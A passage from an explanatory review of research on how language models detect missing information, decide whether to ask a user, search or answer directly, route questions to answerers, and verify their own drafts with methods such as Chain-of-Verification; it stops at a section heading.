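A score near 50% in logic is well above chance, since the average puzzle had about 38 values to choose from. But a simple program that searched the rules to a depth of ten steps found a right question 99.8% of the time. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are out of date, but the gap between subjects is still instructive.

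To test whether the scores were low because the models couldn't solve the puzzles at all, Li and colleagues kept only problems that a model had solved in at least one completed version. GPT-4o's score for choosing the right question rose from 24.5% to 33.4% in block planning but stayed at 27.4% in logic. They conclude that being able to solve a problem isn't enough to know what is missing from it. The logic filter is weak because the completed puzzles have true-or-false answers, so a model could pass by guessing. Gemma 2 2B, a very small model, passed the filter on 1,101 of the 1,150 puzzles but chose a right question about one time in a thousand.

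#### Removing a fact from a trivia question

The task that Toles and colleagues designed is closer to ordinary factual question answering, and the model has to write its own question. For each HotpotQA question, they took the sentences needed to answer it and deleted one at random. The model being tested could ask one question. A second, small model replied by picking a sentence from a pool that contained the deleted sentence, the other needed sentences and about 39 irrelevant ones. A third model then tried to answer the original question with the chosen sentence added.

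They scored each questioner by recovery, the share of the loss from the deletion that its question made good:

recovery = 100 × (score with reply − score without) / (score with all facts − score without)

On 400 test questions, the answering model scored 53.0 with a fact missing and 71.7 with every fact present. The score measures how much the wording of its answer overlaps with the correct answer. Replies to GPT-4o's questions raised the score to 61.6, recovering 46% of the gap. Replies to questions written by a person raised it to 68.8, recovering 84%. Llama 3 8B's questions recovered 12%, less than the 30% recovered by a program that just repeated the original question.

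Many of the bad questions were about facts already in the model's input. GPT-4o was told that Roger Egeberg had served in the Nixon administration and had to say when that president held office. It asked which president Egeberg had served under, whereas the person asked when Nixon was president. Llama 3 had to compare the ages of Arthur Conan Doyle and Penelope Lively, and it asked for Conan Doyle's birth date, which was in its input.

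The human score comes from a single person, one of the paper's authors, who presumably knew how the answering model picked its sentences. The dummy program's 30% also suggests that the answering model favoured sentences sharing words with the question, so recovery partly reflects wording. Even so, the gap is wide, since the person's questions recovered the deleted sentence 68.5% of the time and GPT-4o's only 36.2%.

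#### Several missing facts

*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the logic and mathematics problems to cases where several values are missing, and adds gene regulation, medical diagnosis and the game Twenty Questions. Its benchmark, MT-InfoSeek, has 5,251 problems and mainly measures whether the replies a model collects are enough to determine the answer, regardless of the answer it gives.

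The difficulty of a problem is k, the smallest number of values guaranteed to settle it. Suppose an animal that can swim must be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle, and the model can ask whether it has gills, whether it lays eggs and whether it has feathers. If the animal is a shark, asking about gills is enough, since only the shark has them. If it is a turtle, the model needs all three questions, because each answer rules out only one of the other animals. The model can't know in advance which animal it is, so k is 3.

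Models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash nearly always noticed that something was missing from the logic problems, and judged them complete only 0.6% of the time. But when two or more values were missing, the models counted them correctly less than half the time, and with two missing they guessed too low more than four times as often as too high. They were worse at identifying which values were missing. No model chose exactly the right pair in more than 40% of cases, or the right three in more than 20%, and telling the models how many to look for helped only a little.

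Asking questions one at a time often worked better than asking the same number in a batch, presumably because each reply can guide the next question. In mathematics, however, restricting models to one question per turn often led them to stop too early and guess.

In the logic problems, 12 of 14 models did nearly as well (within five percentage points) when only their second question was useful as when their first was. When one value was missing, models that asked good early questions tended to succeed more often. When three were missing, good early questions were no longer linked to success, and the models that did better tended to be those that kept asking for longer and kept finding useful values.

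Order mattered most in the medical problems, which follow published diagnostic pathways. Huang and colleagues illustrate one pathway with a patient who has arm pain. The model first asks where the pain is worst. The patient says the hand, so the model asks whether the fingers change colour in the cold, and then whether they click or catch when they bend, which points to trigger finger. If the patient had said the forearm, the model would have asked a different question next. Models that asked the right questions in the wrong order gave fewer correct diagnoses than models that followed the pathway, even when both gathered all the necessary facts.

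### Training models to ask better questions

Because examples of good questions are scarce, Toles and colleagues had Llama 3 8B generate its own. For each training problem, the model made up to 40 attempts to write a question that brought back the deleted sentence. They then trained it on the questions that succeeded. On the full set of 7,404 problems, recovery rose from 27% to 37%, compared with 42% for GPT-4o.

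In *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model directly for uncovering hidden information. They gave it professional writing tasks from 25 fields, such as law and civil engineering, but hid the recommended procedure and the required contents of the document. The model could ask up to five questions of a simulated user, a second model that had the hidden text, and it earned a point for each question whose answer drew on that text. GPT-4o then wrote the document, and another model checked it against a list of requirements.

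Documents based on the trained model's questions met 65% of the requirements on average, compared with 50% for the same model (Qwen 2.5 7B) before training and 51% for GPT-4o. Training on imitation conversations made both models slightly worse (46% and 47%), probably because the model that wrote those conversations could see the hidden text, so its questions may have depended on knowledge the trained models lacked.

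The reward formula, as written, gives a question a point even if an earlier question already revealed the same sentence. Expected information gain would avoid this flaw, because repeating a question to a reliable answerer has an expected gain of zero. Much of the hidden text is also about what the document should look like, so many of the rewarded questions were probably closer to clarifying what the user wants than to checking facts.

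In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, Li, Chang and Garcia (2026) wrote a program that tracks every possibility and asks the question with the highest expected information gain, then trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate it. The study used three families of puzzles: working out hidden logic circuits from their outputs, recommending a film after ten comparisons, and guessing a word from feedback on its letters.

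The trained model solved 93% of the circuit puzzles, up from none. It recommended the user's best film in 35% of cases, up from 3%, and found the word in 3.4 guesses instead of 32. The choice of questions mattered, since a model that imitated a program asking random questions found the best film only 18% of the time. Recording an estimate of the user's tastes after each reply also mattered, since a model that learned only the questions found the best film 9% of the time.

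Li and colleagues then trained models on two families of puzzles and tested them on the third. None of the models learned to ask better questions in the new family. On word guessing and films, success was about the same as without training. On circuits, it was zero before and after training, but the questions got worse. The untrained model's questions gathered enough information to identify the circuits in 46% of puzzles, compared with 5% for the trained model's. In a simpler test, models had to pick the most informative of eight ready-made questions, and training on the other two families didn't reliably help with that either. The model evidently learned a separate procedure for each family, not a general sense of which questions are informative. Each condition had a single training run on one small model, so a larger model or a wider range of puzzles might give a different result.

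### Do the puzzle results apply to factual questions?

Most puzzles are easier than factual questions because they list everything the model could ask about, and the answers it receives are almost always right. To check whether a couple crossed the Forth Bridge, a model has to come up with its own questions about the wedding date, the timetable and the alternative route, and any of the answers may be wrong. One might therefore expect a model that fails at the puzzles to do even worse with facts.

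A model's scores on puzzles are not a good guide to how often it will ask the right factual question, such as one about bridges or patents. Factual questions often have a familiar form. Comparing two people's ages always requires two birth dates, and a model has seen many such comparisons in training, whereas the rules about Alice are new in every puzzle. Scores also vary widely between kinds of puzzle. All the problems in *QuestBench* have the same formal structure, with one value missing, but GPT-4o chose the right question in 97% of the mathematics equations and 27% of the logic puzzles. Skill also failed to transfer between puzzle families, which is a further reason not to expect practice on puzzles to improve a model's factual questions.

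Some of the patterns recur outside the puzzles. Asking questions in the wrong order hurt models in medical diagnosis and in Kang and Li's searches for film directors. Good questions also did not guarantee good answers in Battleship, film recommendation or Twenty Questions. In Twenty Questions, Huang and colleagues gave several models the same finished dialogue, and the stronger models identified the object more often. These tasks have little in common, so the gap between asking good questions and using the replies well is probably general.

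There is less evidence that models underestimate how much information is missing, because the clearest measurements come only from logic puzzles. Toles and colleagues deleted only one fact per question and allowed only one question, so their task can't show whether a model would stop asking too soon. Deleting two or three facts and letting the model decide when to stop asking would test this on real facts.

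## Deciding whether to ask, and whom

Even a question that could change the answer may not be worth asking. A search costs time and money, a person can lose patience, and a misleading reply can spoil an answer that would have been right. A simple rule weighs the benefit against the cost. A model should ask when

(accuracy after asking − accuracy without asking) × cost of an error > cost of asking

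Suppose a wrong answer counts as a loss of 10 and asking a question as a loss of 1. If asking raises the chance of a right answer from 70% to 85%, it prevents a loss of 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 on average, so the question is worth asking. If it raises the chance from 90% to 95%, it prevents a loss of only 0.5, and the model should answer straight away. With these losses, a question is worth asking only if it adds more than ten percentage points. If a wrong answer is a loss of 100, as it might be when someone asks about a drug dose, anything over one point is enough.

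The model can guess the costs roughly, but the accuracies are harder to estimate. It must estimate how likely its own answer is to be right without knowing the right one. It must also predict how much a reply would help, which depends on the answerer. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) call these quantities need and utility in *To Call or Not to Call*. Need limits utility, since a model that already has the right answer can't gain from asking. But a model can need information that a search engine can't provide, such as the date of a private wedding.

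### Estimating the chance of being right

The simplest signal is the model's stated confidence. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) summarizes earlier research showing that models can often separate the questions they are likely to get right from those they aren't, but tend to be overconfident, especially when a question needs long reasoning or differs from their training data.

A model's confidence is calibrated if it matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Researchers can also calculate confidence from the probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) did this for seven open models on multiple-choice questions, after adjusting the figures on 1,000 questions with known answers. On 2,291 new questions, confidence differed from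 accuracy by only 2 to 6 percentage points on average. But a model that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% is perfectly calibrated, and its confidence still can't be used to tell which questions need help. Gemma 4 E4B came close to this in another of the paper's experiments, where it rated its confidence in trivia answers from 0 to 9. After adjustment, every answer had the same confidence, 52%.

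Agreement between samples is a second signal. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday, a strong hint that it didn't have the fact. *Knowing What's Missing* (Jain and Garimella, 2025) shows that a single run can also mislead when a model judges whether it has enough information. A model was given a news passage saying that Metallica's 2004 earnings rose to $43.1 million thanks to a tour, and was asked whether the passage contained enough information to say what the band earned from the tour. One run judged that it did and another that it didn't. The share of questions with conflicting verdicts rose most between the first run and the second, and levelled off after four. Samples can also agree on a wrong answer. A model that has wrongly learned that the Forth Bridge opened in 1889 may give that year every time. Four or five runs can also use more resources than the search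 they are meant to avoid.

A third signal comes from the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes while processing the input. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, had six open models attempt arithmetic, factual questions and code-tracing tasks without tools, and labelled a task as needing a tool if the model failed it. For each model, they trained a probe, a small program that predicts from the hidden states whether a task needs a tool, on 900 of these tasks. Given one new task that needed a tool and one that didn't, the probe scored the first as more likely to need one 89% to 96% of the time.

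The figure was lower, 83% to 91%, for tasks of medium difficulty, where models sometimes succeed and sometimes fail and a good signal matters most. The factual questions also make the probe's task easier than it would be in practice. The easy ones ask for things like the capital of France, and the hard ones are about invented people and events. A probe can separate these by detecting an unfamiliar name, but that wouldn't help it catch a wrong date for a famous bridge.

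Wu, Lee and colleagues trained similar probes, which generally predicted the need for a search more accurately than the models' own reports did. Their probes for a search's utility were unreliable, as one would expect, because hidden states from before a search can't contain what the search engine will return.

The fourth signal is a test of whether the information at hand is sufficient. It is most useful after a first search, when the model must decide whether to ask again. Jain and Garimella gave GPT-4o a question and some passages and asked whether the passages were sufficient to answer it. GPT-4o was right between 59% and 88% of the time, depending on the dataset. In a longer method they tried next, a small model writes five statements of what is missing, a program picks the most typical one, and GPT-4o checks whether that information really is absent. This raised accuracy from 59% to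 72% on the full version of MuSiQue, Trivedi and colleagues' multi-hop dataset, and from 64% to 79% on a set of questions about BBC news stories.

On FaithEval, a benchmark that removes the key sentence from a passage, the longer method did worse, with 58% accuracy against 78%. In one case, the missing sentence said that the government owned the rail lines in the Australian state of Victoria. The passage still listed the companies that ran the trains, and the method treated this as enough to infer who owned the lines. When Jain and Garimella told GPT-4o to reject inferences, accuracy rose to 90%. But they used only the unanswerable part of FaithEval, so a stricter standard was bound to help, and a program that always replied "insufficient" would have scored 100%. The improvement from 70% to 84% on SQuAD v2, which mixes answerable and unanswerable questions, is better evidence.

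### Whether models act on what they can estimate

A model might have a good estimate and still fail to act on it. Sun and colleagues found that the models they tested used tools far too often by default. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Telling models that tools were expensive reduced necessary calls as well as needless ones. A better method was to let the probe decide and to begin the model's reply with a sentence such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool". This removed 38% of the calls and lowered accuracy by 1.7%.

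You and colleagues tested the ask-or-answer rule itself. Their seven models could answer a multiple-choice question or pass it to an expert, whose accuracy and price were in the prompt. A right answer earned one point from either source, so under the rule a model should ask when

its confidence < the expert's accuracy − the price

One experiment tested 54 combinations of the expert's accuracy (60%, 80% or 95%), a fixed penalty for asking and a penalty for waiting. With the largest waiting penalty, 1.5 points, a model that asked scored at most −0.5, even if the expert was correct, while a model that answered wrongly on its own scored zero. Asking was therefore always worse than answering, however unlikely the model was to be right. The seven models still asked in 21% to 94% of cases. In a wider test of 46 models with the same waiting penalty, the rate of asking was reliably above 5% in 28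 models and above 50% in 16.

The models asked more often when their confidence was lower, but they barely responded to anything else in the rule. When help was free and the expert's accuracy went from 60% to 95%, asking should have risen by 42 to 72 percentage points, but the actual changes ranged from a 4-point fall to a 6-point rise. Adding a small charge made four of the models ask more often, by 12 to 14 points, possibly because any mention of waiting for an expert draws attention to the option of asking. Adding only the statement that the expert replies after 0 seconds, with no points at stake, increased asking in five of the seven models.

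The models could almost always tell which of two numbers was larger. But when given their own accuracy, the expert's accuracy and the penalty for asking, they picked the better action in only 59% to 69% of cases. This rose to at least 83% when they were given both expected scores. The test may understate what they could do with time to calculate, because they had to answer with a single digit and no reasoning beforehand. Putting such scores beside a real question made three models worse at answering it, by 6 to 36 percentage points in one setting.

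A better solution is to apply the rule outside the model. A study by You and colleagues stored answers to 2,000 trivia questions from eight models and from a larger one, Qwen3-32B, that served as the expert. A program used the models' confidence ratings to choose between each model's answer and the expert's. It earned 0.18 to 0.27 points more per question than the models' own choices. A simpler program that used only each model's average accuracy did just as well, so the confidence ratings added nothing. But the average may be enough only because the questions were all of one kind. A program couldn't use it to decide that a model should look up a railway timetable but answer directly about the capital of France.

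Commercial products can do better on a simpler version of the choice. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, wrote 200 questions about news from two days in November 2025, after the models' training had ended, and 200 about common knowledge. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched for 90% to 92% of the news questions and for only two of the 200 others. Mistral Small searched for 39 of 191 news questions and got 38 of those right, but on 90 more it abstained without using its search tool. (Mistral's prompt discouraged unnecessary searches, and a programming slip meant that GPT-5 mini never received that instruction, so the comparison isn't quite fair.)

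Part of this apparent self-knowledge is a reaction to wording. Over half of the news questions contained a year or a word like "recent", but only one of the common-knowledge questions did. Pathirage and Srijomkwan scored models from −1 to 1 on the news questions, mainly rewarding a search followed by a right answer and penalising a failure to search. The two selective products scored about 0.84 on news questions that contained a year or such a word and 0.58 on those that didn't.

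Even a strong model can misjudge when to search. Wu, Lee and colleagues had models describe 500 people, places and other things from real chat logs under three conditions: never searching, always searching, and deciding for themselves whether to search. They scored the descriptions from 0 to 1, then worked out in hindsight whether searching was the best choice for each item. The percentages below show how often the model searched.

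| Model | Never searches | Always searches | Own choice | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |

Searching every time barely improved GPT-5.5's descriptions overall, because it made some better and others worse. For GPT-OSS-120B, search improved 44% of the descriptions that the model could not write well alone, but it made 32% of the good ones worse. The scores in the hindsight column are somewhat inflated, because GPT-5.5's output varies from run to run, and picking the better of two varying scores raises the average even if searching makes no difference.

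### Searching when there is nothing to find

Search can also hurt by making a model less willing to abstain. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) collected 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some unanswerable questions concern the unknown ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"). Others rest on a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or leave out something essential ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state). Each unanswerable question has an answerable counterpart of similar length and subject, such as how many cubs a tiger has. Nine models answered the questions with no tools and then with up to ten Wikipedia searches per question. GPT-4o mini, one of the nine, judged the responses and counted an abstention as correct when the question had no answer.

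With search, mean accuracy on the answerable questions rose 13.3 percentage points, from 55.5% to 68.8%, while correct abstention on the unanswerable ones fell 7.0 points, from 54.7% to 47.7%. The 24.0% gain and 12.8% loss that Xie and colleagues report are relative changes.

Much of the loss also comes from one small model, Hermes 3 3B, whose rate of correct abstentions fell from 60.8% to 27.5% with search. The other eight lost about 2.5 points on average, and Kimi K2 improved slightly. (Xie and colleagues report an average of 54.7% without search, but the nine separate figures average 53.6%, which would make the overall loss about six points.) Half of the questions in this set are unanswerable, which is surely a larger share than among the questions people ask. If that share were one in ten, the reported averages would give a net gain of about 11 points from searching, compared with about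 3 on this set.

Searching costs more, and Xie and colleagues measure by how much with tokens per correctness. A token is a word or piece of a word, the unit in which models read and write. The formula is

tokens per correctness = Σ(g + 0.25x + 500s) / number of correct responses

Here g is the number of tokens the model writes for a question, x is the number it reads, and s is the number of searches. The weights reflect typical prices, at which reading a token costs a quarter as much as writing one, and a search costs as much as writing 500. If a model writes 200 tokens, reads 2,000 and searches once, the question costs as much as writing 200 + 500 + 500 = 1,200 tokens. If it spends this on each of 100 questions and answers 60 correctly, it spends 2,000 tokens per correct response. In the experiment, the average doubled with search, from 382 to 765. The measure leaves out one part of the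 ask-or-answer rule, how bad an error is, because it counts a false statement and an unnecessary "I don't know" equally against the model.

#### From no searches to nineteen

To see when searching stops being useful, Xie and colleagues varied the number of searches that OpenAI's o4-mini could make, from 0 to 19. The second column averages its accuracy on answerable questions and how often it correctly abstained on unanswerable ones.

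| Searches allowed | Correct overall | Tokens per correctness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.4% | 722 |
| 1 | 59.9% | 3,527 |
| 3 | 60.9% | 4,661 |
| 7 | 60.7% | 6,510 |
| 19 | 60.1% | 9,120 |

Most of the benefit came from the first search. Accuracy on answerable questions peaked at about seven searches, but by then a drop in correct abstention had offset the extra right answers. Over the whole range, correct abstention fell from 52.3% to 46.3%. Allowing nineteen searches instead of three nearly doubled the cost and made the model slightly less accurate. The shape of the curve is more reliable than its absolute values, because the study's main results give o4-mini a cost of only 1,020 with up to ten searches, and Xie and colleagues don't explain the difference.

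They also checked how many searches the models needed by cutting each successful sequence short to see if the response stayed correct. Six models averaged 0.62 searches per question when 0.36 would have been enough. That is about 70% too many, but only about one unnecessary search for every four questions.

The contents of the search results help explain why abstention suffers. Few people write pages explaining that a question has no answer, and only 13% to 22% of the documents that the models retrieved for unanswerable questions indicated a problem. The models abstained correctly about 90% of the time or more when all the documents indicated a problem, but less than 20% of the time when none did.

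Changing the prompt more than made up for the loss. Telling six models that they could abstain raised correct abstention from 50.2% to 60.2%, while accuracy on answerable questions fell only from 71.4% to 69.9%. It also made the models cheaper to run. Adding examples of good abstentions raised correct abstention to 63.4%. As with the sentence that kept models to their reference material, much of the problem seems to be that the models had not been told they could decline.

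### Blaming the question

Deciding to ask is only half of the choice, because the kinds of gap described earlier call for different answerers. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty*, built a benchmark called ConfuseBench to test whether models can tell which one they need. It has 650 cases from five datasets that cover general questions, technical support, expert advice and the use of software tools. In every case something prevents a good answer, and the model must choose between three remedies:

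- In 250 cases the documents lack a necessary fact, so the model should search.
- In another 250 the question is ambiguous, so it should ask the user.
- In the other 150 the documents contain the answer but a model failed to work it out, so it should reason step by step.

The best model, Qwen2.5 72B, chose correctly 55% of the time, and GPT-4o 49%. Llama 3 70B scored 41%, only slightly above the 38% it would have scored by calling every question ambiguous. It recognised 97% of the ambiguous questions, but only 12% of the cases where a document was missing and 2% of those where the model's own ability was at fault. Its precision implies that it called about 95% of all cases ambiguous. GPT-4o called about 70% ambiguous, and recognised its own limits in only 20% of the cases where ability was at fault.

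Irrelevant documents make a model more likely to ask the user a question when it should search again. In one example, a user asks when the song "Lost Boy" by Troye Sivan came out, and the search returns pages about a song of the same name by Ruth B. The model asks which singer the user means, although the question names Sivan.

Liu and colleagues found that models chose better between reasoning further, searching and asking the user if they first wrote down a question and then considered what sort of answer it would have. If the question only rewords the original, the model hasn't understood the problem and should reason further. If the answer is a single objective fact, the model should search, and if several answers would be equally reasonable, it should ask the user. For a request to find the best yoga class in "my city", the model might write "Which city?", which only the user can answer.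 Once it has the city, it might write "What yoga classes are there?", which a search can answer.

When a model is unsure whether its question is open or factual, Liu and colleagues give it a made-up answer and ask for a different one. A model given "New York" easily suggests London, which is a sign that the question is open, but it tends to repeat a made-up answer to a factual question. This test seems unreliable for dates, since a model given 1890 for the opening of the Forth Bridge could just as easily suggest 1889. Writing the question first raised GPT-4o's score from 49% to 57%, and adding the test raised it to 61%. The two steps together raised Llama 3 70B's score from 41% to 55%.

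### When a search agent should ask the user

These older models chose from a short list of remedies. A search agent, a model that decides for itself what to search for over many steps, has no such list to remind it that it can ask the user. In *When Search Agents Should Ask*, Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested eleven more recent models as search agents with DiscoBench, a set of 211 multi-step questions, mostly in Chinese. They took clear questions and made them unclear in 463 places, usually by replacing a specific detail with a vague one or inserting an error.

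One question is about a game from Pathea Games that won a bronze prize at a certain awards ceremony. In the unclear version, the game only "won an award", which is true of both *My Time at Sandrock* and *My Time at Portia*. An agent that picks the wrong game can go on to identify a publisher and then another game by that publisher, without any sign of a mistake. If the agent asks a suitable question, a simulated user supplies the missing detail.

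When the models got no hint that the questions might be unclear, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro did best, with 43% of its final answers right. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 41%, Claude Opus 4.7 got 40% and Qwen3.6-Max got 12%. Five of the models also answered clear versions of the questions, and each scored 27 to 40 points higher on those. Qwen3.6-Max asked the user only about seven questions per 100 tasks, but 95% of them were on target, so its weakness was in detecting when it should ask.

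A hint in the prompt made models better at detecting the unclear places. Averaged over ten models, a score combining precision and recall rose from 45% to 65%. Final accuracy rose less, from 29% to 34%. Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy fell by one percentage point, even though it asked almost twice as often.

Tao and colleagues compared how nine models handled the same 146 unclear places. Models that searched and then asked the user got past them 93% of the time, compared with 57% for models that guessed after at most three searches and 52% for those that guessed after more than three. Tao and colleagues regard long searching without asking as a major failure, since a model that keeps finding several candidates has good reason to consult the user. The extra searches didn't necessarily do harm, because models probably search longer in places they find harder. Part of the advantage of asking also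 comes from the setup, in which the simulated user always has the missing detail and never minds the interruption.

Models asked the user too often in ConfuseBench and too rarely in DiscoBench. This difference is probably due as much to the set-up as to the models. ConfuseBench offers asking the user as one of three remedies for a known problem, while DiscoBench leaves the agent to discover that there is a problem. A mention of waiting can also change how often models ask, as You and colleagues found. These results suggest that the rate of asking depends heavily on how a prompt presents the option.

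### What a routing rule needs to know

Routing means choosing an answerer for each question. The ask-or-answer rule extends to it by giving every available answerer a value:

value = (accuracy with this answerer − accuracy without asking) × cost of an error − cost of this answerer

The model should ask the answerer with the highest value, or answer directly if none has a value above zero. Suppose the penalty for an error is 10 and the model has a 60% chance of being right about the year the Forth Bridge opened. All figures in this example are invented.

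| Answerer | Accuracy after asking | Cost | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself, in a separate prompt | 70% | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Search engine | 90% | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Railway historian | 98% | 5 | −1.2 |

The search engine is the best choice here. If the penalty for an error were 100, the historian would be the best choice, with a value of 33 against the search engine's 29.5. All three would be nearly useless for finding the date of the great-grandparents' wedding, so the model should ask the user.

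For some questions, no available source is reliable, so the rule also needs a penalty for abstaining. If the penalty is 3 for abstaining and 10 for an error, a model should abstain whenever its best available chance of being right is below 70%. Nobody yet knows who will win the 2030 World Cup, so the model should abstain without searching.

Most of these numbers differ by type of question, and a developer can estimate them from past questions with known answers. The developer must measure the accuracy of the model's final answers, because even a correct reply adds little if the model misuses it. The routing program must then identify the type of each new question, which the models in ConfuseBench failed to do. It also needs a measure of how serious an error would be, which may depend on something only the user knows, such as whether the date is for a quiz or a gravestone.

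Looking up the answer can replace some of this guesswork. *Evolve* (Hovagimian, 2026) describes a system in which a model with 2 billion parameters draws on a store of short articles written by larger models. If the store has an article close enough in meaning to the question, the small model uses it. Otherwise a larger model writes a new article, which stays in the store for later questions. The small model never has to judge whether it has the fact. On 750 questions from three sets, its accuracy rose from 20–33% to 60–84%, and reusing articles cut the calls to larger models by more than half. However, the system consults a larger model about any new topic, even one the small model could handle alone. A matching article may also cover the right subject without containing the answer. For example, an article on the Forth Bridge may not give the year it opened.

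## When the model answers its own questions

A model that answers its own verification questions gets no facts from outside, so it can only correct mistakes about things it already knows. The case for self-checking therefore depends on three claims:

- A model answers a narrow question, such as where one politician was born, more accurately than it handles the same fact in a long list or essay.
- Its new answers don't copy the draft.
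- When a new answer conflicts with the draft, the model notices and makes the right change.

All three conditions have to hold. Accurate new answers don't help if the model ignores them, and a model that relies on inaccurate ones may make a good draft worse.

### Chain-of-Verification

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, built a method on these claims. They used Llama 65B, a Meta model without training as an assistant, so their prompts contained a few worked examples. They illustrate the steps with a request for politicians born in New York City:

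1. The model writes a draft, which lists Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg among others.
2. It reads the draft and writes questions about the claims in it, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
3. It answers the questions. Clinton was born in Chicago, Trump in Queens and Bloomberg in Boston.
4. It rewrites the list to fit the answers, leaving out Clinton and Bloomberg.

Dhuliawala and colleagues tried four versions of the third step, which differ mainly in what the model can see.

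| Version | Where the model answers the questions | Can it see the draft? |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | In the prompt where it writes them | Yes |
| Two-step | In one new prompt with all the questions | No |
| Factored | In a new prompt for each question | No |
| Factor+revise | In a new prompt for each question, followed by another that compares the answer with the draft | Only when comparing |

In the biography task, the final prompt falsely presents the model's own answers as coming "from another source", which may make the model more likely to revise.

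### Narrow questions and broad ones

One test had 56 questions like "Who are some politicians who were born in Boston?" Only about 17% of the names in Llama's drafts were correct according to Wikidata, a public database. When the model answered a verification question about each name, about 70% of its answers were correct. The model often listed a name even though it had the fact that ruled that name out.

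However, the two percentages measure different things. To list politicians from Boston, the model has to recall people given a city, but to check a name, it has to recall a city given a person. Models often do better in one direction, as in Calderon and colleagues' Oasis example. The verification questions may have helped partly because they reversed the direction, not only because they were narrow.

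An accuracy of 70% also doesn't guarantee a good list. Of every 100 names in the drafts, about 17 were right and 83 wrong. Suppose the model recalls the birthplace correctly for 70% of each group, then deletes every name whose recalled birthplace isn't the city in question. It keeps about 12 of the right names. If none of its mistakes about the wrong names place them in that city, it deletes them all, and every remaining name is right. If all of those mistakes do, it keeps about 25 wrong names, and only 12 of the remaining 37, or 32%, are right.

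The factored version had an actual precision of 32%. It kept 64% of the right names and 27% of the wrong ones, close to the worst case in this calculation. This suggests that when the model wrongly lists someone as a Bostonian and then gets the birthplace wrong, it tends to answer Boston again. But the result would be the same if the model gave the right birthplace and then failed to delete the name.

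The two-step version did best on these lists, with a precision of 36%. It cut the average number of wrong names per question from 2.95 to 0.68, but also cut the number of right ones from 0.59 to 0.38. The revised lists therefore averaged about one name.

Each question in MultiSpanQA has several short answers, such as who invented the first printing press and in what year. On 418 of these questions, factored answering raised the share of the model's answers that were right from 40% to 50%, and the share of the correct answers that it found from 38% to 46%. Deleting answers from a draft can't raise the second share, so the model must have added correct answers that its drafts lacked. This is better evidence that asking again can bring out facts the model had failed to use.

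### Keeping the draft out of sight

The joint version, in which the model can see its draft while answering, raised precision on the Wikidata lists from 17% to 29%. Hiding the draft raised it to 36% when all the questions shared one prompt (the two-step version) and 32% when each had its own (the factored version). On 55 harder questions, such as one asking for orchids found only in Vietnam, the few-shot draft scored 12%, the joint version 15%, the two-step version 21% and the factored version 22%. Most of the improvement over the joint version came from hiding the draft, and hiding the questions from one another added little. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), which compares its own method with the factored version, explains that a model is more likely to catch an error if it can't see the solution it would otherwise rationalize.

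A question can also bring the draft's claim back into the prompt. "Was Michael Bloomberg born in New York?" contains the claim the model is supposed to check, while "Where was Michael Bloomberg born?" does not. On the harder lists, factored answering reached 22% precision with open questions and 19% with yes/no questions. The joint version reached 15% with both kinds, as one would expect if the model could see the claim anyway.

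ChatGPT shows the same weakness in some of the paper's examples. It correctly gave 29 July 1957 as the birthday of Fumio Kishida, a former prime minister of Japan, but said yes when asked whether he was born on 27 July. It also agreed that John F. Kennedy Jr. was born in Boston, then added that he was born at a hospital in Washington.

### Recognising a fact and recalling it

Yes/no questions do have an advantage, because a model can sometimes recognise a fact that it can't produce. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on 150 invented facts, one of which was that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The models learned to judge statements about these facts before they could state the facts. The difference between the two abilities, known as the generation–verification gap, usually shrank with more training. It grew again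 when the models learned unrelated facts, because they lost the ability to state the old facts before they lost the ability to judge them.

The gap also exists in much larger models. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the correct final score 50% of the time. When shown a score, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. These figures aren't directly comparable, since a model that guessed would get half of the yes/no questions right but almost none of the scores. Still, these checks could be useful. Suppose GPT-5.4 gives scores for 100 games and then checks each one with a yes/no question. At the rates above, it would keep 40 of its 50 right scores and 6 of its 50 wrong ones. Precision would rise from 50% to 87%, but the model would abstain on 54 games, including 10 that it had right.

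This estimate is probably too optimistic. The 88% is for wrong scores that Davidson and colleagues supplied. A model's own mistakes should be harder for it to reject, because they were plausible enough for it to generate. Davidson and colleagues similarly note that "Banana" is easier to reject than "London" as the capital of France.

Facts that change are a stronger reason to prefer open questions. When the models were trained further to replace an old answer with a new one, they gave the new answer to open questions but said yes to both the old and new answers in yes/no checks. A draft that names a former office-holder might therefore pass a yes/no check but fail an open one. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 had a milder version of this problem with the weekly American singles chart. They were worse at rejecting the wrong song for a chart position if that song had held the position a week earlier or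 later. More reasoning effort did not make verification more accurate overall, and it made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both true and false statements.

### Noticing a conflict and fixing it

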